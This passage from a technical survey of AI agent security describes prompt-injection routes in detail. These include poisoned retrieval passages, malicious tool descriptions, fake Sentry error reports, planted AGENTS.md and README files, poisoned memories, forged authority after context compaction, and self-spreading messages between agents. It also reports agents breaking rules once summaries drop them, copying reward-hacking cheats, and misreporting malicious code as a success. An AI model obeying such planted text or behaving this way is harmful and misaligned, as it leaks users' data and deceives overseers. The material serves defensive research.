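Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that look for unusual gaps or spreads in retrieval scores. On HotpotQA, two of these detectors intercepted 59 of 60 successful attacks when each question had one poisoned passage. They intercepted none of 96 when each question had five, because the poisoned passages filled the results and left no contrast in the scores to detect.

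### Refusals and approved sources

A system can also reach a low attack success rate by declining to answer. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested this on official guidance to the UK's building rules, where a false number could make a staircase unsafe. The thesis fixed its hypotheses and 150 test questions before the first attack. With five poisoned passages per question and no defence, 22% of the attacks succeeded.

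One layer of the defence checked each answer against its cited evidence. Every configuration with this layer met the target for attack success, but only by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. The layer also reduced accuracy on the clean collection by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, it never found that the evidence contradicted an answer, only that the evidence didn't confirm it.

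Another layer admitted passages only from a list of approved documents. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main configuration, although a variant lost 32 points. This layer checks where a passage came from rather than whether it is true, which may be the most practical defence for a company with an official rulebook. The expense assistant could accept limits only from pages the finance department has signed off, which would exclude the false page however convincing it was. An approved page could still be wrong or out of date.

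The filter also failed to achieve complete mediation. The system, LightRAG, retrieves passages and builds a graph of the things they mention, with a short description of each. These descriptions had no record of their source, and no layer inspected them. In He's thesis, the wording of a genuine amendment left off the approved list still reached the generator through the descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases where this could be measured. Poisoned text also reached the generator this way.

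Users couldn't have spotted the errors from the tone of the answers. Poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points.

### Recovering text from embeddings

The other retrieval channel, which carries embeddings, raises a different question: can anyone read it? Some companies send only embeddings to an outside search service, on the assumption that the text stays private. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is unsafe. Given an embedding *e* and access to the encoder φ that produced it, their method, Vec2Text, looks for the text

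*x̂* = argmaxₓ cos(φ(*x*), *e*)

whose own embedding is closest to *e*. Trying every possible text would take far too long. Instead, a trained model guesses a text, the encoder embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct it. The process then repeats.

Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages embedded with one open encoder. It also recovered 89% of the full names in short extracts from clinical notes. Other researchers had inserted invented names into these notes. With an OpenAI encoder, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for passages of about 81, although most individual words were still correct. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reproduced some of the results closely. After one correction, its reconstructions scored 49.4 on a measure of word overlap, compared with the original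 50.7.

Newer encoders are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to texts of 60 to 80 characters with at most five corrections. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. Common phrasings may have made the health prompts easier to guess. Training the two models for that encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a serious attacker could easily afford.

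Some later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which only needs to query the encoder and requires no training or leaked examples. All the reconstruction attacks the paper surveys need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

An auditor can use the same methods to find out whether an outside service holds salaries or medical details, even if it stores no text. When the text is available, a simpler check is to embed it again and compare the result with the stored embedding. A mismatch would show that someone had altered the text or the embedding, and comparing the exact numbers might also have exposed the index fault that went unnoticed for 11 days. Neither method can show that the page about the €2,000 limit is false, because its text and embedding match.

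Protecting embeddings from a thief without harming the search is difficult. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of random noise lowered search quality by about 2% and reduced the overlap score of the reconstructions to 13% of its original value. They tested this only against an attack that hadn't adapted to the noise. Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number *c*, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can simply rescale each embedding to length 1:

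*ce* / ‖*ce*‖ = *e* / ‖*e*‖  (for *c* > 0)

The secret cancels out. Morris and colleagues therefore advise companies to protect embeddings as carefully as the text they came from.

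## Tool descriptions, memory and summaries: does everything pass the check?

In the building-rules system that He tested, poisoned text reached the generator through descriptions that no layer of the defence inspected. Agents have more such channels. The expense assistant passes nine messages while handling one claim, but its orchestrator may also read tool descriptions, files of standing instructions, saved memories and summaries of its earlier work. A filter on tool results inspects none of these unless a developer extends it to cover them.

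### What tools publish about themselves

Before an agent calls an MCP tool, it requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which can also include descriptions of each field. The agent's software normally puts the list in the model's context so the model can choose a tool. The server can later notify the agent that the list has changed, and the agent then fetches the new version.

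Whoever runs a server can therefore put text in front of the model in every session. Tool-description poisoning uses that text to give the model instructions. Suppose the expense assistant connects to an outside currency converter whose description includes an instruction to also send every email about a claim to a certain address. The orchestrator could follow that instruction even if it never calls the converter, and the email tool would still be working correctly.

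In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a tool description, using an agent connected to two MCP servers. One server gave the agent access to the user's WhatsApp account. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a harmless-looking tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the attacker's server replaced its description with instructions for using WhatsApp, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker. The WhatsApp server had not been compromised. A filter on tool results would not have inspected the instructions, because they arrived in a description. A check on the outgoing message could have caught the theft.

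MCPTox, a benchmark from the same year, planted instructions in tool descriptions on 45 real MCP servers and tested 20 models. OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable, carried out the attacker's goal 72.8% of the time, and the model that refused most often refused in fewer than 3% of cases. These models are now old, so the figures are better evidence that attacks through tool descriptions work than of how often they would succeed against current agents.

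The WebMCP protocol now lets websites offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser, where the agent may be logged in to the user's accounts. In June, Chrome for Developers (2026) warned that a site could hide instructions in the names, parameters or descriptions of its tools, and that an honest site's tools could return malicious text written by other people, such as comments. A filter on tool results covers only the second risk, so Chrome recommends scanning the descriptions before any tool runs, scanning the outputs afterwards, and limiting the agent to sites relevant to the task. Third-party scripts on a page could also add tools in the middle of a session, so a tool may not come from the site's owner.

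Some of Chrome's other advice depends on the site being honest. The Chrome for Developers guidance for tool builders describes labels that mark a tool's output as untrusted or its action as consequential, so that the browser can ask the user to confirm. A shop can use these labels to warn an agent about customer reviews, but a malicious shop can leave them off. The guidance also suggests limiting a tool's description to 500 characters and each parameter's description to 150. These limits are meant to keep tools from running into agents' own safeguards, but 500 characters is still enough for several sentences of instructions.

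### A fake error report and a planted file

Two attacks on programming agents in 2026 show why it matters which channel a check covers. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports research by Tenet Security, a company that secures AI agents. The attack exploits Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites must be able to send it reports, so the credential for sending them is public. An attacker can submit a false report containing text formatted like Sentry's own advice on fixing errors. When a developer asks an agent to fix the open errors, the agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

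Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the code even when developers had told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with credentials that an attacker could use this way, though they had not necessarily been attacked.

The text arrived as an ordinary tool result, so a filter on tool results would have inspected it. The filter might still have let it through, because the user had asked the agent to fix errors and the text looked like instructions for fixing one. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* notes that Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem on 3 June, but that a broader fix remains difficult. Complete mediation is necessary here but doesn't help much on its own, since the check also has to tell a false error report from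 a real one.

In the second case, the planted text was in an instruction file and never passed through a tool. Programming agents look for these files, often named AGENTS.md, in the folder where they start, and treat the contents as directions for the job. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October, describes such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file led an agent to try to install a known malicious package, but Forever's monitoring blocked the installation before any code ran. Nobody established how the file got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without a click and choose its name.

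*An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes a 13-kilobyte file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and, near the end, presented the installation as preparation for the user's task. In tests by the company Forever, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Forever also reproduced the attack on Claude Code and found that about half of its customers ran programming agents in the Downloads folder. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

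A filter on tool results would have missed the file, because the agent loaded it at startup. Forever goes too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, on the grounds that an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. An agent could ask for approval before it obeys an instruction file that came from a browser. Forever notes that operating systems already do this before they run a program downloaded from the internet.

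Such a prompt would have to cover every file that can direct the agent. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder when the folder contains certain configuration files. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack, reported by the research organisation AI Now Institute, that avoids this prompt by using a README, the text file that introduces most software projects. The README recommended running a script as a security check, and the agent ran it when a user asked for security testing. Anthropic had released three patches for attacks through configuration files in the previous six months, but none of them applied to attacks through a README.

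Malicious instructions can also work from a document reached through links in the README. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which malicious instructions worded as direct commands succeeded about 84% of the time. Instructions in a document two links away from the README succeeded about 91% of the time, and a check on the README alone would have missed them.

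### Memories that strangers can write

An agent's memory is also an interface, because the agent saves text in one session and reads it in another, when the original source may no longer be in its context. If the text came from a stranger and the software treats memory as the user's own preferences, the stranger's text gains the user's authority.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious web page or document could make the app save an instruction in its Memories feature, and the app would then send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A filter had only one chance to catch the instruction, when the app first read the page or document. The later conversations contained no malicious page to inspect, and the instruction came from a store the app trusted.

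A system can reduce this risk by saving the source of each memory with its text. If the expense assistant saves a note from the print shop's website saying that the shop is a verified supplier, the note should still carry the label "untrusted" a month later. Girrens and Wang's SPA does this for stored results.

### When a summary drops the rules

Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary is a message from the agent to itself for later in the session, and anything left out no longer affects the agent's decisions unless the software supplies it again.

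In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a summary leaves out a limit on the agent's authority. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent may prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software, but it must wait for the release owner's approval before restoring it. A summary can record the goal, the progress and the available version without mentioning that approval is required. Nothing in the tasks was malicious, and the agent could always complete its work in a permitted way.

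The first study covered six kinds of task and five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Ying and colleagues counted a loss of control only when the agent took an unauthorised action that had a real effect on the simulated environment.

| Rules in the agent's context | Forbidden action available | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | 0% |
| Kept | Yes | 9.3% |
| Dropped | No | 0% |
| Dropped | Yes | 55.0% |

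Dropping the rules led to a loss of control in 62% of 250 runs across ten further kinds of task, in which the goals were urgent and the forbidden action was available. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models. When the researchers restored the rules and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 0%.

The cause was the omission of the rules, not summarising itself. On the four tasks with the highest rates, agents lost control in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the rules, and in none when the summary kept them or when agents had the full original context.

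These zeros don't show that keeping the rules makes an agent safe. In the first study, agents that had the rules still broke them 9.3% of the time when they could. Zero failures in 250 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of about 1.5%. And because the researchers removed the rules deliberately, the experiment measures the harm a bad summary causes but not how often summaries are bad.

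Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, provide evidence on that second question. They took the rules from 20 real agent configurations and summarised them with Claude Code's compaction prompt, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Of the safety rules, 53% survived one round and 10% survived five. A product that reloads its configuration file after each summary would lose fewer, but reloading wouldn't restore a limit the user had stated only in conversation.

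Their remedy is to sort each line by how much it can safely be changed. A rule such as "Never prescribe contraindicated drugs" must be kept word for word, a factual belief can be shortened, and a record of yesterday's work can be deleted. A program then checks that every rule is still present. If the rules and procedures alone exceed the space available, the program reports the result as unsafe instead of shortening them. This preserved 96% of safety rules over five rounds.

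The method depends on a classifier to identify the rules. This is harder than searching for words such as "never", because "the patient is allergic to penicillin" is also a safety rule. The default classifier asks a language model whether removing a line could make some action unsafe. A developer who knows the important limits in advance can store them outside the conversation and add them to every new context, instead of relying on the classifier to find them.

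### When a summary speaks for the user

A summary can also give an agent permission that nobody granted. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied systems such as Progent, which writes its rules for tool calls from the user's request. Progent treats the latest user message as the user's own words. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the model's summary as a user message.

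In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. The session then reaches its limit, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. When the user next asks the agent to continue, Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a policy that permits one transfer to the attacker.

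When a small model wrote the summaries, attacks that Progent had blocked succeeded in 31 of 100 cases after compaction, compared with 33 of 100 for an agent with no defence. In a separate test, Progent's policy did not change when the same summaries were placed in the context as tool results, so the harm came from the text's position.

This failure doesn't apply to Progent as Shi and colleagues released it, because that version writes the policy once per session. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request. Under a fixed policy, the agent completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when the policy could change. A company could avoid the attack by keeping the fixed policy, but its agent would be much less useful in long sessions.

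The attack is most direct when the summary keeps the attacker's account number and the policy then names it. Across one set of banking tasks, summaries kept the number 80% of the time, and 42% of policies named it. How the summary described the payment mattered a great deal. Summaries written with the prompt from Google's Gemini CLI described the payment as blocked, and policies named the attacker's account in 3 of the 20 cases where the number survived. OpenHands, another programming agent, listed the payment as pending work, and policies named the account in 9 of 11 such cases.

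Summaries by stronger models usually flagged planted instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged planted data, such as a notice giving a different account number for the rent. Before compaction, a filter that looks for instructions is unlikely to stop that notice, but a policy based on the user's own words never allowed payments to its account, because the user had already named the payee. After compaction, the system treated the same notice as part of what the user had said. When the user then asked to pay the rent, the policy allowed payments to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

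Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that judges such text without knowing who wrote it. Let *p*_L be the probability that the system permits a payment to an account from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability for an attacker's imitation. Then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

where *P*_L and *P*_A are the distributions of the text in the two cases. This has the same form as Hu and Wang's limit on monitors that read single messages. If the attacker copies the format of real notices exactly, TV is zero, and the system must accept the false account as often as a real one. A better summarising prompt can't change that.

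Deleting account numbers from the summary doesn't solve the problem either. With a prompt that did this, the policy still allowed the attacker's payment in 41% of banking cases, because it often didn't specify the payee. The agent could then reread the poisoned record and fill in the account number.

The proposed fix gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the policy writer receives only what the user typed:

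1. When a user's message arrives, the software attaches a message-authentication code, the kind of keyed tag that Brito and Baquero used for caches.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies the user's messages word for word and adds a tag for the complete list in order.
3. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate checks every tag and confirms that no message is missing. If any check fails, the new policy permits no actions.

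The order and completeness checks matter because an attacker could otherwise replay an old request or leave out a cancellation. In 40 AgentDojo runs under attack, the attacker never got the system to complete an action they wanted, and the gate withstood eight attacks designed to defeat it. An attacker may still be able to block work by making a check fail. The gate can't verify information that the user leaves to a document. If the employee writes "pay the attached invoice", the account number comes from the invoice, and the system has to decide whether to trust whoever sent it.

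Attackers may also target summaries. NVIDIA describes an attack in which a malicious software package supplies an AGENTS.md file to Codex. One step of the attack interferes with the agent's summary. If the expense assistant's manager reads only summaries, similar interference could hide a payment that the manager is responsible for approving.

### Exits nobody counted

Most of these cases concern what enters the system, but attackers also need a way to get stolen data out. They often use routes that a designer didn't think of as channels. In the ChatGPT case, the app displayed an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data, and fetching the image sent that data to the attacker's server. A check on emails and tool calls would have found nothing, because the app normally displays images.

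The Claude Code leak through `ping`, described earlier, also used a side effect of an ordinary operation. The computer looked up a name that contained the secret, such as a key from the developer's settings file.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't classify either case as a failure of complete mediation. It attributes both to excessive permissions and uncontrolled information flows, and in ChatGPT's case also to outside text that could alter its trusted memory. It classifies all eleven of its case studies as failures of information flow, but only three as failures of complete mediation. So checking every channel isn't enough if the rules are too permissive. In practice, an unchecked channel and a permissive rule are hard to tell apart, because a designer who doesn't know that `ping` can carry data has no reason to write a rule against it.

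Data can also leave through the connection to the model. Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) describes settings, found in real use, that sent an agent's traffic with Claude through an attacker's server. That traffic can include everything in the agent's context, so the attacker could read it without having to persuade the model to do anything.

An audit can also miss a way into the system. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that it didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could forge one and have the assistant read the user's email and calendar. Even a perfect text filter wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the attacker's request was a click.

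### Pinning, signing and closing exits by default

A company can pin a tool by recording exactly what it approved. The software computes a digest

*d* = SHA-256(name, description, schema, labels)

and compares it with a new digest each time the server sends its list. If they differ, the tool stays off until someone approves the change. This would have stopped the fact-of-the-day server from replacing its description unnoticed. It would not have helped if the description had been malicious from the start and the user had approved it anyway.

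A signature shows who published a description and that nobody altered it on the way, so a company could accept updates from a trusted supplier without reviewing each one. An attacker can sign their own descriptions, though, so a signature is useful only with a list of acceptable publishers. NVIDIA recommends similar measures for instruction files, including protecting AGENTS.md against unexpected changes and fixing the exact version of each software package.

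The safest starting point for exits is to deny all network access and then permit the destinations a task needs. A forgotten exit then causes a failed request, which someone is likely to notice, instead of a leak that goes unnoticed. The table shows how pinning and default denial would probably have affected five of the cases.

| Case | Pinning | Network access denied by default |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp messages | Stops the changed description | No help, since the data left through WhatsApp, a permitted service |
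| Fake error report | No help, since new reports arrive constantly | Code could still run but could contact only permitted addresses |
| File in the Downloads folder | Stops it if the agent loads only approved files | Little help if the package registry is permitted |
| ChatGPT memory | No help, since memories are supposed to change | Stops the leak if the rule covers images |
| Claude Code and `ping` | No help | Stops the leak if the rule covers name lookups |

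The network rule has to apply below the agent, where the computer makes its connections. Blocking a list of commands would repeat the mistake in Claude Code, because many ordinary programs can connect to the internet as a side effect.

Permitted destinations remain a weakness. The package in the Downloads case came from npm, a public registry that many programming projects need, so blocking unknown websites would not have kept it out. A list of approved packages would have, but developers would have to wait whenever they needed a new one. The expense assistant can be restricted more tightly. Its payment and email tools can each have one permitted destination, and only the subagent that checks suppliers needs the open web. If that subagent never receives payroll data, much less can leak through an exit that its designers overlooked.

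## Messages between agents: whose authority do they carry?

Keeping payroll data away from the subagent that checks suppliers limits what can leak through it, but it still reports to the orchestrator, which can spend money. If the planted line on the print shop's page misleads the subagent, it passes the false claim to the orchestrator, which pays because it relies on the subagent to check such claims.

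The handoff hides the claim's origin, and a filter that looks for instructions will find none in the report. Fei and colleagues found a similar problem when an agent's summary of its own session replaced the user's words. The problem can be worse between agents, because the receiver may have permissions that the sender lacks.

A system may verify which agent sent a message without establishing whose text influenced it, or whether any of those people had the right to request the action.

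### A stranger's request from a trusted account

A weakness in one of Google's code repositories shows how far such a message can get. The repository contains the Python version of the Agent Development Kit (ADK), which developers use to build agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, describes two agents that worked there. A triage agent ran whenever anyone opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and could read, label and comment on the proposal. A second, more powerful agent ran only when a trusted person, such as a project collaborator, called it in a comment.

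The attack had five steps:

1. An outsider opened a pull request containing a note for the triage agent. The note presented a call to the second agent as a normal part of the project's procedure.
2. The triage agent followed the note and posted the call as a comment.
3. The software that screens such calls checked which account had posted the comment. Google had given the triage agent an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so the check passed.
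4. The second agent started work with the outsider's text as its instructions.
5. Google hadn't restricted this agent's built-in tools, so the outsider could use it to run commands and steal its access token.

The token didn't allow direct changes to the code, but it did allow editing other people's comments, submitting reviews and changing labels. An attacker could therefore make it look as if a maintainer had requested a review of a malicious change and the agent had approved it. A maintainer would still have had to merge the change.

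Lisichkin tested the chain in a copy of Google's set-up, not the live repository, but the early steps were realistic because other researchers had already made the live triage agent post text of their choosing. Google accepted the report in June 2026 and hardened the repository, but didn't pay a reward because the attack depended on deceiving a maintainer.

Within days of the discovery, Google added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed issues that outsiders opened, and posted its comments from the same collaborator account. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted person requested it, and ran with credentials for both that account and a Google Cloud project. Google had removed the affected workflows by 2 July. It judged the risk to be lower than it appeared because any code would have gone through a further internal review.

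The sender check worked correctly in both cases. The comment did come from a collaborator's account, and a stricter check would have produced the same result. Lisichkin advises companies to give each agent its own narrow identity instead of a person's account. An agent should also be unable to start a more privileged one without passing a control that planted text can't satisfy.

### When a subagent reports a false error

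The attack through the triage agent required that agent to follow an outsider's instruction, but a subagent can also pass on an attack by accurately reporting what it found. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this control-flow hijacking, because the attack changes which agent acts next.

In the simplest example, a user asks a system to read a file. An attacker has put a fake error message in the file, saying that the file can be opened only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reports the error, and the orchestrator, whose job includes working around errors, tells another agent to run the file. This gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

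They tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three multi-agent frameworks. In the main test, a web page led the system to a file with harmful code. The paper gives average attack success rates of 45% to 64% across the five set-ups, compared with at most 1% for ordinary prompt injections. The true averages are probably higher, because the paper's results for individual models imply 67% to 77% for the three AutoGen set-ups, and the printed averages match those of a different test.

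Refusing harmful requests did little to protect these systems. Systems running GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when a user asked directly, but ran it in 58% to 90% of the hijacking attempts. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported to the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then instructed the agent to run the code.

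The models date from 2024, so the rates may be much lower with current ones. But the method still worked in 2026, when fake Sentry reports hijacked programming agents by presenting an attack as advice on fixing an error.

### Changing messages on the way

An attacker who can intercept messages between agents doesn't need to plant anything on a web page. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent-in-the-middle attack, in which an outside model reads the messages sent to one agent and sends that agent malicious instructions. After each exchange, the outside model revises its instructions based on how well the last ones worked. The attacker can't change the agents or any other messages.

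The table gives attack success rates for GPT-4o agents in AutoGen. The attacker tried to make the group give a wrong answer in a specified form, refuse to answer, or add a function to its code that scanned the user's file names.

| How the agents were connected | Wrong biology answer | Refusal to answer biology questions | Extra function in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 93.1% | 96.3% | 95.2% |
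| Tree of six | 40.7% | 93.7% | 90.4% |
| Three agents, all connected | 43.9% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Four agents, random connections | 51.5% | 89.2% | 82.6% |

A chain is the easiest structure to monitor because it has the fewest channels, but if nobody monitors them, having so few can help an attacker as much as an auditor. The chain was also the easiest structure to attack with wrong answers, because the last agent had no other message to compare with the victim's.

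Discussion between agents protected somewhat against wrong answers but little against the extra function. One likely reason is that a wrong answer contradicts what the other agents have worked out, while an extra function leaves the rest of the program working. The timing of the attack also mattered. In the fully connected group, wrong answers succeeded 95.3% of the time when the attacker targeted the third agent to speak instead of the second, because the other agents had less discussion left in which to object.

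### Messages that pass themselves on

In a larger network, one message can reach agents that the attacker never contacts. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person, and the agents posted in forums, exchanged private messages and traded goods.

In one test, the researchers sent an agent a message that looked like a relay game. It asked the agent to fetch its user's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, billed to the agents' users.

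A filter could have recognised the repeated instructions, but another attack left no such text to find. The attacker told one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and report back on its set-up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions instead of forwarding the request, so nothing in the messages it sent showed that an attacker was involved. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact.

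Checking with other agents could also fail. In a third test, the attacker registered three accounts that posed as auditors and vouched for one another, and many agents accepted their agreement as confirmation. Microsoft Research presents these tests as case studies without success rates, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of such messages more systematically in *Mind Viruses*. They used a language model to write messages that promoted an idea or an action, then repeatedly kept and revised the ones that spread best. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything they hadn't saved to a file. A message therefore survived only if the receiving agent saved it and later passed it on.

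When agents retold an idea in their own words, it often changed. A message about the importance of American technology became one about the computer system the agents were running on. The most durable messages avoided this with instructions to save the text word for word and send it to the next agent. These instructions clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that messages need them. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its files were likely to make it pass the message on.

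The message also spread more often when an agent saved it in its file of standing instructions, which its software loaded at the start of every session. Agents that saved the message there infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that saved it elsewhere, largely because the latter more often never tried to pass it on. Software that prevents agents from rewriting their own standing instructions might therefore slow the spread without having to recognise the message.

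The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the standing instructions warning agents about self-spreading ideas. It reduced infections to almost zero, even when the researchers evolved new messages to defeat it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Messages also spread less when agents believed they were on a social network, which suggests that agents consider a message's apparent source.

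Susceptibility varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The same method produced no messages that spread successfully through a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited.

These results favour reading the messages that agents send each other. Ordinary work rarely requires an agent to copy a colleague's message into its own instructions and send it to others, so a request to do this stands out. The success of the warning suggests that models can recognise such a request once it has been described to them, and a reader at the boundary between agents could use the same description to spot it.

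### When cheating spreads without instructions

Agents can also copy bad behaviour that nobody asked them to copy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code that catered to particular tests, and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

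In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, which an automated check had labelled accepted or rejected. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most. The rows come from different experiments, so each has its own comparison.

| What the agent was shown | Cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
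| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% | 96% when the acceptance stood |
| A sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% | 6% with an empty record and no such sentence |
| Honest programs from six teammates, all failing the faulty test | 14% | 0% with an empty record |

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the latest programs of six neighbours. These programs had no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The spread therefore depends heavily on the task, and it also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test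 in all 84 cases where it could read an accepted cheat.

A filter that looked for instructions would have found nothing in these records, because the cheats were programs that contained no instructions to copy them. A reviewer that knew the rules could still identify them easily. In one experiment, a model reviewed each program before the next agent could read it and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected programs stayed in the record with their labels, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them cheated.

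Detection was therefore not the main problem. A filter that removed the rejected programs might have worked much better than one that labelled them, but Vaid didn't test this. The cases in the last two rows of the table are harder for any filter. The sentence about acceptance accurately described the process, and the six failing programs were honest work. There was no good reason to filter out either, yet both increased cheating.

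Agents may have copied cheats because they treated acceptance as permission. In their written reasoning, they often cited the acceptance as their reason to copy, although the automated check had the authority to report that a program passed the tests but not to waive the rule against cheating. Vaid also suggests that a cheat gives agents a working method, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

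Warnings were less reliable here than in *Mind Viruses*. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted into the record. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept a program only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. In the expense assistant, this would mean that agents shouldn't treat another agent's successful payment as a precedent until someone has checked that the claim met the company's rules.

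### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a natural way to secure messages between agents. It resembles the authentication tags that Brito and Baquero used for caches, except that anyone can check it with a public key. The sender's software uses its private key to compute a signature *s* for the message *m*, and the receiver's software checks it:

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = true or false

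If the system keeps its private keys secret, the signature check succeeds only when the sender's software signed exactly that message. An agent-in-the-middle attacker without a key could no longer alter messages unnoticed or insert new ones in another agent's name.

But the calculation uses only the keys, the message and the signature, not the web pages, files and earlier messages that led the sender to write *m*. The subagent might report "supplier verified" after checking an official register or after reading the planted line. The two messages can be identical, and both signatures are valid, so a signature proves that the subagent sent the message but doesn't show what influenced it.

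A signature on the triage agent's comment would have confirmed that the comment came from the collaborator account, but the screening software already had that information. On Microsoft's platform, a signature would have correctly identified the "onboarding buddy", and each of the three false auditors could have signed its own messages. Signatures would still help an investigator trace an attack from one agent to the next, but only if the system kept the messages.

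### Carrying the source through a summary

A system can record influence as well as identity by attaching integrity labels, a tool from information-flow control, to messages between agents. The subagent's report would then be labeled untrusted, like the print shop's page, whatever its wording. If the orchestrator uses the report in a message to another agent, that message is untrusted too. In Google's repository, the triage agent's comment would have been untrusted because the agent had read a stranger's pull request. A rule that only trusted comments may start the second agent would have stopped the attack.

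Ordinary software has to attach the label, because a model misled by a web page might omit it or choose the wrong one. This is manageable inside one company's system, but between companies the receiver has to trust the sender's software to track its sources accurately. A signature on the label proves only that the sender vouches for it. Microsoft Research recommends provenance logs for networks of agents but hasn't tested them as a defence.

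Labels also reduce utility, as described earlier, because almost every report from an agent that reads the web is untrusted. They would not have prevented the cheating in Vaid's experiments either, because every program came from a teammate working on the same problem, with no outside source to make it untrusted. To prevent it, a label would have needed to record what the automated check was entitled to approve.

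### Fixing who may call whom

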